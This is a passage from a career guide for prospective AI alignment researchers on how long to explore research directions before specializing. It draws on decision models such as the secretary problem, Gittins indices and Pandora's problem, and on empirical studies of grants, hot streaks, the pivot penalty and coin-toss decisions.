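| 2 | 14 | 17 |
| 5 | 9 | 15 |
| 10 | 6 | 15 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 14 |

Two advisers whose mistakes are unrelated are at least as good as any number whose mistakes correlate at 0.5. Five is a sensible number if they are independent, because the next five remove only another 3 points of error. Asking a different sort of adviser would be better than asking more of the same sort if their mistakes are correlated.

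Independent advisers may be hard to find in a field as small as alignment, where many researchers have worked in the same few organisations and read the same forums. Five of them might all tell a newcomer that theory is a dead end because they heard the same talk, or all rely on one mentor's opinion of her. She can reduce the problem by asking people from different organisations and research traditions, and showing each a piece of her work without mentioning what the others thought. Someone who hires machine learning engineers outside alignment could judge her code without sharing the field's assumptions.

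The *Advanced series* recommends asking people who have selected candidates for the job in question and are likely to be honest. Even friendly experts may not be. Krizan, in an article by Iowa State University (2014), says people judge their own abilities poorly partly because they get inaccurate feedback, since praising someone is easier than risking hurt feelings. Zell and Krizan add that people usually take such praise as a sign of ability. Averaging several advisers' estimates doesn't remove this bias, because politeness raises all of them. As with mentors after a trial, a newcomer should ask for a comparison, such as how many of the last ten beginners the adviser worked with were further along than she is.

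An average also leaves out the reasons behind the estimates. If four advisers put her chance at 60% and the fifth says 10% because she can't get a visa, she should find out whether she can get one rather than rely on the 50% average.

### Early failures and late successes

The best evidence on early failure comes from a comparison of 623 junior scientists who narrowly missed grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005 and 561 who narrowly won them. The two groups had looked alike until then, so the comparison is close to an experiment. The winners received an average of $1.3 million over five years.

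Over the next ten years, the people who had missed and stayed active published about as many papers as the winners. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were hits (in the top 5% by citations for their field and year), compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

Survivorship could explain this result. A near miss raised the chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system by about 13 percentage points, and perhaps the weaker scientists left. To test this, the researchers removed winners with many papers but few hits until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near misses still did better. Failure may have taught those who stayed something or made them work harder, but the researchers couldn't identify the mechanism.

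The people who left still matter to someone deciding what a setback means for her. Suppose each group starts with 100 people and everyone who stays writes one paper. If all the winners stay and 13 of the near misses leave, the winners produce about 13 hits and the remaining 87 near misses about 14. That removes most of the near misses' advantage, although some of those who left the NIH system may have done good work elsewhere. A narrow failure is therefore a poor reason to quit, but there is little reason to expect it to help.

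In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) studied 2,887 physicists whose publication records covered at least 20 years, and counted the citations each paper had received ten years after publication. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Someone who will write 40 papers therefore has only a 10% chance that their most-cited paper is among the first four. Most physicists published their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but the number of papers they wrote each year was enough to explain this.

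To account for the pattern, Sinatra and colleagues proposed a simple model:

citations = *Q* × *p*

Here *Q* is a lasting quality of the scientist and *p* is the luck of the project. A scientist with a *Q* of 4 who picks a project with a *p* of 5 gets 20 citations. One with a *Q* of 2 who picks a project with a *p* of 15 gets 30, and looks better if judged by that one paper.

Their estimates also imply that a beginner's first paper is weak evidence about her, whether it flops or does well. On a logarithmic scale, where the two factors add instead of multiplying, *Q* contributes 0.21 to the variance and luck 0.93. Lasting differences between scientists therefore account for 0.21 ÷ 1.14, or about 18%, of the variation between papers. If that share is the reliability of one paper, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.47 for four papers and 0.82 for twenty.

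Survivorship is a bigger problem here than in the grant study. The physicists had all kept publishing for decades, so the data leave out scientists who quit after a few papers. Somebody whose first three papers failed can't use these careers to estimate her chance of writing a good one later. The 18% might also be higher among beginners, who probably differ more from one another than scientists who have survived 20 years of selection. *Q* may reflect a scientist's university or field as well as ability.

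Good timing can also make an early record look better. Neel Nanda led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind by the age of 26, and told 80,000 Hours that this was mostly luck. He entered the field while it was tiny and growing quickly, so he soon became one of its most experienced people. He had joined as an individual researcher, and when the previous lead stepped down, he didn't know whether he would be good at leading a team. This is one successful person's account, but it suggests that a first year in a crowded field may not compare fairly with his.

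### Does fast improvement matter more than present level?

80,000 Hours thinks that how fast someone improves predicts their long-term success better than their current level does, but it cites no study for this, and the closest evidence is mixed.

Sinatra and colleagues' results favour level. They compared the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers each, and for 95% of them *Q* changed no more than luck would explain. For 71% of scientists, an estimate of *Q* from their first 20 papers also predicted reasonably well their h-index, a combined measure of output and citations, after 40 papers. This prediction was easier because the first 20 papers count towards the later h-index.

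The same data offer weak evidence that skill improves over a career. Physicists with a very highly cited paper almost tripled their yearly output over their careers, while those without one increased theirs only modestly. But writing more papers gives anyone more chances at a highly cited one, so growing output may have produced these papers without any growth in skill. The physicists had also finished their training, and a beginner may change more in six months than they did in ten years.

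The argument for looking at improvement depends on present level mostly reflecting past practice, which may not be true. In a meta-analysis that 80,000 Hours cites, Macnamara and colleagues (2014) found that practice explained about 20% of the differences in performance in fields such as music, chess and sport, but only about 1% in the professions. Other researchers dispute the exact figures, and practice looks less important among professionals than it would among novices because nearly all professionals have practised for years. Even so, someone who is much weaker than another person may not catch up just by practising more.

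Improvement is also much harder to measure. Suppose a beginner's skill rises by 4 points a month, and luck typically moves the score of any one project by 10 points. Luck then moves the difference between two scores by about 14 points (10 × √2), much more than a month's progress. After a year, her gain of 48 points would be easy to see. An unlucky first project can also make an ordinary second one look like rapid progress.

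She can avoid much of this noise by comparing her current level with that of people who have practised for as long and started from a similar background. If they all began knowing nothing, whoever is ahead after 200 hours has improved fastest. A newcomer who can do after 200 hours what most people manage only after 400 is a fast learner, even if her latest project went worse than the one before.

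## What mathematical models say about how long to explore

When a newcomer spends a month trying out another research direction, she gives up a month of work on the best direction she already knows. She may miss work that suits her far better if she never explores, but exploring for too long leaves her little time to use what she finds. Decision theorists call this the exploration–exploitation trade-off. It applies the idea of value of information to a sequence of choices rather than a single test.

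Whether a trial is worthwhile depends heavily on the time left, as an invented example shows. A newcomer's current path produces 3 units of value a year. A new direction would produce 10 a year if it suits her, which has a 10% chance, and 1 if it doesn't. She can find out by trying it for a year, then stay or go back. In the trial year she expects 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. In each later year she expects 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, because she keeps the new direction only if it suits her.

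| Years left | Stay on the present path | Try for a year, then choose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 30 | 35.2 |

The year-long trial loses 1.1 in the first year and gains 0.7 in each later year, so it is worth doing if she has more than about two and a half years left. If a one-month trial revealed as much, it would be worth doing if she had more than about two and a half months left.

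She will most likely go back, since there is a 90% chance the new direction won't suit her. If she had to stay in it for good, she would expect only 1.9 a year, so the whole gain comes from being able to leave.

### The secretary problem

The most famous answer to how long to explore is 37%. It comes from a puzzle about an employer who interviews applicants for one job in random order. She knows how many there are and can rank the ones she has met, but she has to accept or reject each on the spot and can't call anyone back. She counts hiring anyone but the best applicant as a failure.

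If she rejects only a few people before she starts choosing, she learns too little about how good applicants can be. If she rejects most of them, the best one is probably among those she rejected. When there are many applicants and she automatically rejects a share *x* of them, then takes the next one who beats them all, her chance of getting the best is:

−*x* × ln(*x*)

This is highest when *x* is 1/*e*, or about 37%, and by coincidence her chance of success is then also about 37%.

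With three options, the strategy is to reject the first and take the next one that beats it. This finds the best option in three of the six possible orders. But a beginner who spends a month each on experiments, proofs and conceptual essays can go back to whichever suited her best. If a month on each is enough to rank them, she will always find the best one.

The rule also prescribes too much exploration for anyone who would be happy with second best. In one variant, the employer's payoff is the quality of the applicant she hires, scored on a scale where every score is equally likely. With 100 applicants, she should be willing to hire someone from about the tenth onwards, instead of rejecting the first 37.

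Applied literally to a 40-year career, the 37% rule would mean exploring for almost 15 years. It assigns no value to useful work done in that time. The model fits job offers that expire within a week better than it fits research directions.

### Bandits and the Gittins index

A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. The gambler plays one machine at a time and learns a little about it from each play. Unlike the employer, she collects payouts while she learns and can return to any machine.

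John Gittins found the best strategy, which mathematicians had long doubted anyone could do. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) repeat a story about a well-known researcher who, when told the problem had been solved, replied that it wasn't the kind of problem that can be solved. Gittins's method gives each machine a number, now called its Gittins index, that doesn't depend on the other machines. The gambler always plays the machine with the highest index.

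The index is a sure payment. It is the amount that would leave the gambler indifferent between taking that payment every time and playing the machine with the right to switch to the payment whenever she likes. In the invented example, if *L* is the average number of years left after the trial year, the index of the new direction is:

index = (1.9 + *L*) ÷ (1 + 0.1 × *L*)

| Average years left, including the trial | Index of the new direction |
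|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 7.2 |

With ten years left, the newcomer should try the new direction, which yields only 1.9 a year on average, even if her present path yields 5. 80,000 Hours similarly advises people to aim higher than they otherwise would, especially if they have a long time horizon.

Gittins's result depends on several assumptions. A machine must stay the same while nobody plays it, and playing one must teach the gambler nothing about the others. Switching between machines must carry no penalty. Future rewards must also lose value at a constant rate, as they would if a researcher's work had the same chance each year of ceasing to matter. With a fixed end date and several machines, the rule can give the wrong choice.

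### Why long shots can come first

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) studied a simpler case that he called Pandora's problem. Each option is a closed box. Opening a box has a cost and reveals exactly what the box is worth, and the searcher keeps one box at the end.

In an example from Scully and Terenin, a searcher already has a box worth 10 and can open two others for 1 each. The safer one has a 1 in 2 chance of containing 14, the riskier one has a 1 in 5 chance of containing 18, and otherwise they are empty. She should open the riskier box first, which is worth 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for the reverse order. This is true even though the safer box would be the better choice if she opened only one, with an average of 11 compared with 10.6.

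Whichever box she starts with, she opens the other one if the first is empty, so the order matters only when a box is good enough to end the search. Finding 18 first saves her the cost of opening the safer box, and she loses nothing by leaving that box for later, because it will still be there. The riskier box's worst outcome doesn't affect the order, since she never has to keep it.

The index turns this into a number. For the safer box it is 12, because a searcher who already had 12 would gain 2 half the time by opening it, which exactly covers the cost of 1. For the riskier box it is 13, because she would gain 5 a fifth of the time. For any box that contains either a reward *R* with probability *p* or nothing, and costs *c* to open, the formula is:

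index = *R* − *c* ÷ *p*

So a newcomer who thinks she has a small chance of being an outstanding theorist and a good chance of being a decent engineer may do well to test theory first. But if two directions would be equally valuable to her, *R* cancels out and she should start with the one whose test takes less time relative to its chance of success. A two-week test with a 10% chance of success works out to 20 weeks per success, and a ten-week test with a 30% chance works out to 33 weeks, so she should take the two-week test first even though it is less likely to succeed.

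Testing options in the wrong order often makes little difference. Weitzman describes a company with two possible technologies, where the best plan is to start with the one that will probably fail. That plan is worth 56.3 and the reverse order 55.9, a difference of less than 1%. The gap can be much larger in other cases, but a newcomer who has spent a week deciding which two-week test to take first has probably lost more than she could gain from choosing the better order.

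The ranking also depends on guesses about the rewards. In *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, tlevin (2022) advised people early in their careers to work through the things they might be very good at, starting with the one that would do the most good, which tlevin took to be technical alignment research. In May 2023 tlevin withdrew that conclusion for most people because AI governance now seemed more tractable and alignment research less so, but still stood by much of the reasoning.

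80,000 Hours' *Career exploration* argues that exploring is worth even more to people who want their careers to have a large positive impact. Weitzman's result supports this if the best outcomes vary more in impact than in pay, since a wider spread of good outcomes raises an option's index.

### Job-matching models

In Jovanovic's model (*Job Matching and the Theory of Turnover*, 1979), nobody knows at first how productive a worker will be in a particular job, but she and her employer learn this more precisely the longer she stays. Workers leave when the match looks poor enough, so those who stay tend to be well matched. This can explain why people change jobs less often after years in the same one, even if they have learned nothing there except how well they fit.

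An invented example shows how slowly people can learn their fit from their performance. In this example, lasting fit varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck changes each month's performance with a standard deviation of 20. After *n* months, the best estimate of someone's fit is a weighted average of her own record and the average person's fit, with a weight of *n* ÷ (*n* + 4) on her own record. If she performs 10 points below average in her first month, she should expect to be only 2 points below average in the long run. If she still averages 10 points below after a year, she should expect to be 7.5 points below in the long run.

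In the first month, a researcher has more to gain from staying than she does later, because she might still turn out to be excellent. Her standard for continuing should therefore start low and rise as she becomes surer of her fit. She would be doing the opposite if she demanded proof of talent early and then became more forgiving because she had already invested so much.

Robert Miller extended this approach in 1984 from single jobs to whole occupations. Gorry explains that such models imply young workers should choose the riskier of two occupations with the same expected return, since they have more to learn from it and can leave if it goes badly. Antonovics and Golan add in *Experimentation and job choice* that jobs reveal skill at different speeds. They found patterns in American data consistent with workers accepting lower wages to learn more about their skills. A newcomer to alignment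 research might similarly prefer a job where she designs some of her own experiments to a better-paid one where she only runs other people's.

*An Estimate of a Sectoral Model of Labor Mobility* (1990) found that most moves between jobs come from poor matches, and that being able to move raises expected earnings by roughly 8.5% to 13%. This estimate covers the whole labour market and depends on the model being right. The option to move could be worth more in research, where the best people may produce many times as much as the typical researcher.

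### Where research careers break the assumptions

Researchers improve with practice, so a first year in a new direction understates what a person could do there later. If the newcomer in the horizon example would produce only 1 unit in the trial year even when the work suits her, the trial is worthwhile only with a horizon of almost four years or more. Fryer and Harms (2013), in *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information*, modelled a choice between a familiar option and an unknown one in which skill grows with use and fades without it. In their model, the best plan is to try the unknown option first, if at all, and never return to it after leaving, because skill at it fades while it goes unused. Some people who would have done well at it still leave after a run of bad luck, which is the hot stove effect again.

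Practice can also be a reason to start with something easier. Gorry reports an objection by Jovanovic and Nyarko (1997), who argued that people in real careers learn on simple tasks before they take on harder ones, instead of moving from risky work to safe work. Neel Nanda's plan for beginners follows this order, leaving research taste until after the skills that are quicker to learn. A beginner who tries to lead a research agenda in her first month will probably fail whether or not she has the talent, so she learns almost nothing about her fit from trying. de Melo and Papageorgiou show that Gittins indices still help to solve the problem when skills and information partly carry over between occupations. Carry-over makes exploring less wasteful. For example, someone who learns Python for interpretability can also use it to check a theoretical idea.

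Options also change while a person explores. MATS has become far more selective since summer 2022, so someone who spent the next four years exploring elsewhere would face much harder competition on returning. Mathematicians call a bandit problem "restless" when its unused machines change, and Fryer and Harms note that nobody knows the best strategy for such problems in general. Their own model is an exception because skill changes in a predictable direction.

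Returning usually involves some loss too. In the three-year version of the horizon example, the trial gains only 0.3 units, and the newcomer has a 90% chance of going back. If going back lost her a third of a unit, about six weeks of her present work, that would cancel the gain. *On Learning and Information Acquisition with Respect to Future* cites a proof that no index rule is best for every bandit problem once switching carries a penalty. A person can still calculate the gain for her own case, and arranging unpaid leave instead of resigning may increase it more than any reordering of her tests.

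Finally, a short test only partly reveals fit. Shaposhnik (2025) studied a version of Pandora's problem in which the searcher can pay less to open a box partway, and found that this makes the problem much harder to solve exactly, but a small case is still manageable. Suppose the newcomer with a 10% chance of fitting first does the software engineer's four-week project, which 70% of people who fit and 30% of those who don't would pass. She will have two years left after it.

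Of 100 people like her, 34 would pass, and 7 of those 34 would fit, so a pass raises her chance of fitting to about 21%. That is slightly too low to justify switching for good, so the project would be worthless if it were the only test available. But it is high enough to justify the year-long trial, which gains 1.3 units over the two years after a pass. If she fails, she stays where she is. The project is worth 0.44 units on average, and she gives up at most 0.23 by doing it. Going straight into the year-long trial without the project would have lost her 0.4.

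### Short AI timelines

People who think about careers in AI safety disagree about how much time newcomers have to explore and then contribute. The case for specializing now rests on forecasts like that of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, which quotes that forecast, adds that for many purposes people want their plans to produce results before AI transforms the world, since the transformation would probably disrupt plans that take longer. Jack Clark, also of Anthropic, argued in 2026 that AI research and development had a 60% chance of being automated by the end of 2028. If either forecast is right, a newcomer who spends a year exploring may have little time left to contribute.

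If a newcomer is certain that she has only two years, the horizon example supports this worry, and she should stay on her present path. Few people are that certain, and because every extra year adds the same 0.7 units, the average number of years left matters more than the most likely number. Clark's 60% works out at about a 29% chance each year, if the chance stays constant. Automation would then have about an even chance of arriving within two years, but the average wait would be about 2.9 years, because it might take much longer. A newcomer who uses this whole forecast, rather than treating two years as a deadline, should try the new direction, even if her work becomes worthless on the day automation arrives.

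She may also think that her work matters more if AI arrives soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing each scenario by its probability and by how much a person could achieve in it. The trial loses 0.4 units of work if she has two years and gains 5.2 if she has ten. If she thinks the two scenarios are equally likely, staying is better only if a unit of work is worth more than 13 times as much in the short one.

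Exploring loses more impact if it postpones her whole career than if it replaces one ordinary year. tlevin guessed that a year's delay reduces the lifetime impact of someone in policy by 10–20%, if AI arrives in about 20 years. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied in 2022 that it was better to assume a constant yearly chance of AI arriving. Using a 5% yearly chance, and productivity that grows by 30% a year to a peak of 100 times its starting level, Todd estimated the loss at 6.6%. A year of exploration would then be worthwhile if it led to a path about 7% better. At Clark's odds, a year's delay makes every later year of a career 29% less likely to happen, so the new path would have to be about 40% better.

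Todd still argued for flexibility in a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours. The interview sets out three scenarios, from AI that outperforms people at most tasks by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and Todd thinks not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline. A new graduate has far less influence today than a senior official, so has more reason to prepare for later. Todd would have people ask when their own impact will peak, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*.

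Todd also expects automation to raise the value of many skills before lowering it. Cash machines halved the staff each bank branch needed, but banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers rose for 20 years. It fell only once customers could bank on their phones. Todd therefore advises people to "ride the wave" of whatever is most valuable at the time instead of looking for a permanent answer. Switching in this way is easier for someone with several skills.

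This doesn't always favour exploring, because the result depends on which skill loses its value first. Suppose the newcomer has three years, and automation cuts the yearly value of her present path from 3 to 1 in the last year. Staying is then worth 7 and trying the new direction 7.5, so the trial gains more than before. If automation instead cuts the new direction to 1 in that year, staying is worth 9 and trying 8.6. Someone who expects AI agents to take over routine experiments before they can choose good research questions should be wary of a long trial that teaches her only to run experiments.

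The dispute matters much less for tests that last a few weeks. Clark's odds imply only about a 3% chance that automation arrives in any given month, so even someone who accepts that forecast usually has time for a one-month test before committing to a direction.

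## Whether researchers who explore first do better

Models of exploration rest on the assumption that trying several directions helps people find one that suits them. An ideal test would randomly assign some young researchers to explore for a year and others to specialize at once, then compare their work a decade later. Nobody seems to have run it. Researchers have studied students, scientists, athletes and people who made decisions by coin toss, and the results conflict.

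### Students who choose a subject later

The closest thing to an experiment is a comparison of English and Scottish universities. English students apply for one subject while still at school and study little else, whereas Scottish students usually take several subjects for two years before they choose. *Discovering One's Talent* (Malamud, 2009) compared how often graduates of the two systems took jobs unrelated to their degrees.

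Students who choose late have less specialized skill to lose by switching, so the Scots should switch more if university mainly teaches such skills. But they have also had more chances to notice a poor fit before choosing, which should make them switch less. Among people who graduated in 1980, about 42% of the Scots switched, and Malamud estimates that studying in Scotland lowered the rate by about 6 percentage points. Learning about fit therefore seems to have mattered more than having less specialized skill to lose.

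Undecided English students might have gone to Scotland for its flexibility, so Malamud based this estimate on where people lived before university. Two further checks support it. Welsh students specialize as early as English ones, and Malamud found no difference in switching between the two. The English and Scots also didn't differ after postgraduate degrees, which are specialized in both countries. Within engineering, where moving from mechanical to electrical work counted as a switch, the Scots again switched less. Such a move is closer to a choice between kinds of alignment research than a move from history to banking is.

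The comparison covers school as well as two years of university, because Scottish pupils take five or six subjects in their final school exams and English pupils take two or three. Even this much extra breadth prevented only about one switch in eight. People can also stay in a field without doing well in it. Malamud found in *Breadth vs. Depth* that graduates who switched to unrelated work earned less at first but caught up after several years, so choosing the wrong subject early seems to have set them back only temporarily.

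### Broad periods before a run of good papers

Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, looked at what 20,040 scientists did before their hot streaks, which are runs of papers with unusually many citations. They sorted each scientist's papers into topics according to which papers cited the same sources. They then measured how widely the papers in a given period were spread. If a scientist wrote *n* papers and a share *p*ᵢ of them was on topic *i*, the spread is:

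*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ × ln(*p*ᵢ) ÷ ln(*n*)

Six papers on one topic score 0, and six papers on six topics score 1. Two papers on each of three topics score 0.61. The chemist John Fenn worked on many unrelated problems in the years before his hot streak and scored 0.55. During the streak he concentrated on electrospray ionization, for which he later won a Nobel Prize, so his score fell to 0.25.

Fenn's pattern was common. A hot streak was 19.2% more likely to begin when a scientist moved from a broad period to a narrow one than at a random point in the same career. A 10% chance, for example, would rise to about 12%. Streaks were less likely than usual when a broad period didn't lead to a narrow one, or when a narrow period didn't follow a broad one. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern among artists and film directors.

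They call the effect modest, and it comes from comparing different periods of the same careers, so it doesn't show that scientists who explore a lot do better than those who explore little. Success may also cause the focus, since someone who stumbles on an excellent idea will write her next several papers about it, whatever she was doing before.

After exploring, scientists were less likely to settle on the topic they had tried most recently, or the one whose papers had the most citations. A newcomer who tries experiments, proofs and essays shouldn't automatically commit to whichever she did last, or to the one that won the most praise, since praise for a single project may mostly reflect luck.

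### World-class performers who started slowly

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 datasets on nearly 35,000 top athletes, chess players, composers, scientists and others. The very best adults had typically practised more disciplines when young than people who ended up just below them, and had improved more slowly in their main one. World-class athletes, for example, had played two other sports for an average of nine years.

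For science, the review compares Nobel laureates with winners of other major awards. The laureates had more experience of other disciplines or of work and hobbies outside science, by 0.58 standard deviations. If breadth follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen laureate would have broader experience than a randomly chosen winner of another award about 66% of the time. German laureates also took longer to get their first professorship than winners of the country's top national award. Their breadth may partly explain the delay, since studying a second subject takes time.

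The review also reports that early stars and later stars are mostly different people. Of every 100 athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 18 also did so as adults. Those 18 made up only 28% of the adult internationals, so there were about 64 adult internationals for every 100 junior ones. Only 12% of the 146 people in the two groups combined competed internationally both as juniors and as adults.

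Early success was still a very good sign. Junior internationals were 49 times as likely as other athletes to compete internationally as adults. They are a minority of adult internationals only because they make up less than 1% of young athletes. An unusually good start is encouraging, but a beginner who does fairly well could still become excellent.

The main comparisons include only people near the top, and this selection could explain why early and later performance are *negatively* related among the very best. Güllich and colleagues argue that range restriction can't explain it, and they are right that a narrower range alone would only weaken a positive relationship. But selection can also create a negative one, as it did between coding and research scores among the six people admitted to the invented fellowship. Similarly, if scientists get nominated for a Nobel Prize either for a strong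 record since youth or for one great discovery, nominees with slower starts will tend to have greater discoveries, even if starting slowly doesn't help anyone.

Some of the samples are also very small. The chess comparison is between 15 players who reached the world's top three and nine who ranked fourth to tenth. The two papers are not fully independent evidence, because Liu and colleagues' data are among the 19 datasets.

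Güllich and colleagues suggest three reasons why breadth might help. People who try several disciplines may find a better match, become better learners, or run less risk of burning out or getting stuck in something they no longer enjoy. Only the first reason involves learning about one's fit. If breadth makes people better learners, a month spent writing proofs could help someone who would have chosen experiments anyway. The evidence doesn't yet show which of these explanations are right.

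### The pivot penalty

Evidence on individual papers favours specializing. Hill and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) found that papers have less impact the further their authors move from their earlier work, an effect they call the pivot penalty. They measured this distance by comparing the mix of journals a paper cites with the mix its author cited before. A biologist who had never cited an economics journal, and then wrote a paper citing nothing else, would have moved as far as possible.

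People might change topics because their work is already going badly, which would make pivots look more harmful than they are. But the penalty also appeared when outside events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, drew scientists into new areas. This makes it more likely that changing topics itself lowers a paper's impact, at least for a while.

The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version, praises the data but finds the benefits of pivoting underexplored. It also mentions other possible explanations for the penalty, such as the timing of a pivot's rewards, and questions the use of journals instead of fields to measure pivots. That last concern would be serious in alignment. An interpretability researcher who borrows a method from neuroscience would start citing new journals without changing her subject,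 and much alignment research appears on forums rather than in journals.

In the studies that Güllich and colleagues summarize, adults performing below world class did better if they had practised more in their own discipline, and practice in other disciplines made a negligible difference. Young performers who practised other disciplines more did worse. Someone who hopes to become a solid research contributor therefore has less reason to seek breadth for its own sake than the studies of Nobel laureates suggest.

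The pivot penalty and the hot-streak pattern can both be real, because they concern different stages of a career. Suppose a researcher's papers in her old area get 10 citations each. She writes one paper in each of three new areas, and these get only 6 each, which is the pivot penalty. Exploring has lost her 12 citations. In the third area she finds a problem that suits her, and her later papers there get 15 each, which is a hot streak. Each of these gets 5 more citations than a paper in her old area would have, so after three she is ahead.

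If none of the three areas suits her, she returns to her old one and has lost the 12 citations for nothing. A pivot can therefore hurt the next paper on average and still be worthwhile for someone who expects to write many more.

An established physicist who moves into alignment will probably face some penalty whichever direction she picks, though perhaps less in theory, where she can use more of what she knows. Hill and colleagues found the penalty at every career stage, but their measure only applies to people who have published before, and a recent graduate has little earlier work to move away from. The graduate can also explore through two-week projects that never become papers, so exploring takes a few weeks of her time rather than leaving her with a year of weaker publications.

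### Changing course when torn

Some people finish their tests and still can't decide whether to leave their current path. For *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) set up a website where people stuck on a decision could toss a virtual coin to settle it. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about whether to quit a job and 1,203 about whether to go back to school. Levitt surveyed people two and six months later.

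Many people ignored the coin. On important decisions, though, those whom it told to make a change were about 11 percentage points more likely to make one. Because chance alone decided who got heads, the two groups were alike at the start. If the coin affected people's happiness only by influencing what they did, Levitt could estimate the effect of changing as:

effect of changing = (difference in average happiness) ÷ (difference in the share who changed)

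In a hypothetical example, people who got heads are on average 0.2 points happier than people who got tails, and 11 more in every 100 of them make the change. The people who changed because of the coin would then be about 1.8 points happier as a result (0.2 ÷ 0.11).

On important decisions, people whose coin toss came up for change were happier six months later than people whose toss came up for staying as they were. In the working paper, *Heads or Tails* (2016), Levitt estimated that changing raised happiness by about one standard deviation, which is very large. The estimate for quitting a job was also large, but imprecise. After two months the effect on happiness was still unclear, so someone who regrets a move in the first few weeks may be judging it too early.

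People who are evenly torn should, on average, do about equally well whichever option they take. The coin's users did better by changing, which suggests that they had been too cautious. But they were unusual. Most came through the Freakonomics podcast, blog and social media, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. They had chosen to let a coin help with a major decision, and may have been worse than most people at making changes on their own.

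Many users also didn't answer the surveys. Levitt asked some users' friends and relatives what the users had done. Of the users who had followed the coin by these reports, about 86% answered the two-month survey, compared with 80% of those who had gone against it. Levitt thinks this difference probably exaggerates the coin's influence on decisions, but sees less reason to expect a strong bias in the estimated effect on happiness.

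Happiness is weak evidence of performance, which is the bigger difficulty for a career decision. The experiment also provides little evidence about exploring itself, because for someone who has sampled directions for a year, committing to one would be the change. The happiness estimates exclude choices between two new options, such as which college to attend, so they can't help anyone choose between theory and experiments. Levitt's results are most useful to someone who can afford to leave her job and is still evenly torn after doing the tests of personal fit. They give her some reason to lean towards leaving.

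### Who is missing from the data

Studies of successful people leave out those who explored and never found anything. Liu and colleagues included only scientists with at least 20 papers and a career of ten years or more. The invented figures below show how much this could matter:

| | Explorers | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Started out | 100 | 100 |
| Still in research after ten years | 40 | 80 |
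| Had a run of excellent papers | 20 | 32 |
| Success rate among those who stayed | 50% | 40% |
| Success rate among all who started | 20% | 32% |

Beginners did better by specializing, but anyone who looked only at the people who stayed would recommend exploring. Either group could do better in the real figures, since specialists may also leave when their one subject doesn't suit them.

People may also explore because they are already doing well. A scientist with a permanent post can spend two years on an odd question, while a colleague on a one-year contract probably can't. If the first does better work, the reason may be her job security. Nobel laureates' wide interests could also reflect unusual energy or ability, which would have helped them in science anyway. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing the same scientists at different times and controlling for the impact of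 their work, but can't rule it out.

Malamud shows how such differences can mislead. At British universities where more students changed subject, more graduates also took jobs unrelated to their degrees. This is probably because students who are unsure what they want choose flexible universities, not because the freedom to explore leads to poorer matches. The comparison between England and Scotland suggests that this freedom leads to better matches.

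Malamud's comparison and Levitt's coin-toss study handle this problem best, because most students didn't choose which country they grew up in and the coin tosses were random. But Malamud measured whether people stayed in their field, and Levitt mainly measured happiness and satisfaction. Neither study shows whether people who explored went on to do better research.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to alignment. Athletes practise other sports for years as children, which is very different from a 25-year-old spending a month on proofs. In established sciences, a latecomer has to catch up with experts who have decades of experience. Alignment is much younger, so someone who changes direction within it may have less catching up to do. But someone who explores for two years could lose the advantage that Neel Nanda got by entering interpretability early, when it was small and growing.

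### Alignment researchers' own careers

There appears to be no systematic evidence on how often alignment researchers have changed direction, or on whether those who changed do better work. Fellowships publish figures on admissions, mentors' ratings and publications, but these don't show whether people who tried several kinds of research did better than those who chose one at the start.

Examples of individual careers are easy to find but prove little. Sam Marks and Jacob Hilton both came to alignment after advanced training in mathematics, but neither history shows whether trying several directions helped. Nanda's rapid rise seems to favor specializing. The available accounts are also skewed, because people who try several directions and then return to software engineering rarely write about it.

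A fellowship such as MATS could collect better data by asking all its fellows, including those who later leave the field, which kinds of research they had seriously tried and for how long, and then following them for about five years. Suppose 50% of specialists and 60% of explorers succeed by some agreed measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the fellowship would need about 385 people in each group, or 770 in all. At 126 offers a round, that would take at least six rounds.

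The comparison would still be hard to interpret, because someone whose first direction goes well has little reason to try a second. Specialists could look better just because many explorers had started with a poor fit. A fairer study would take fellows willing to do either and randomly assign half to try two or three short projects before choosing, and the other half to begin their main project immediately.
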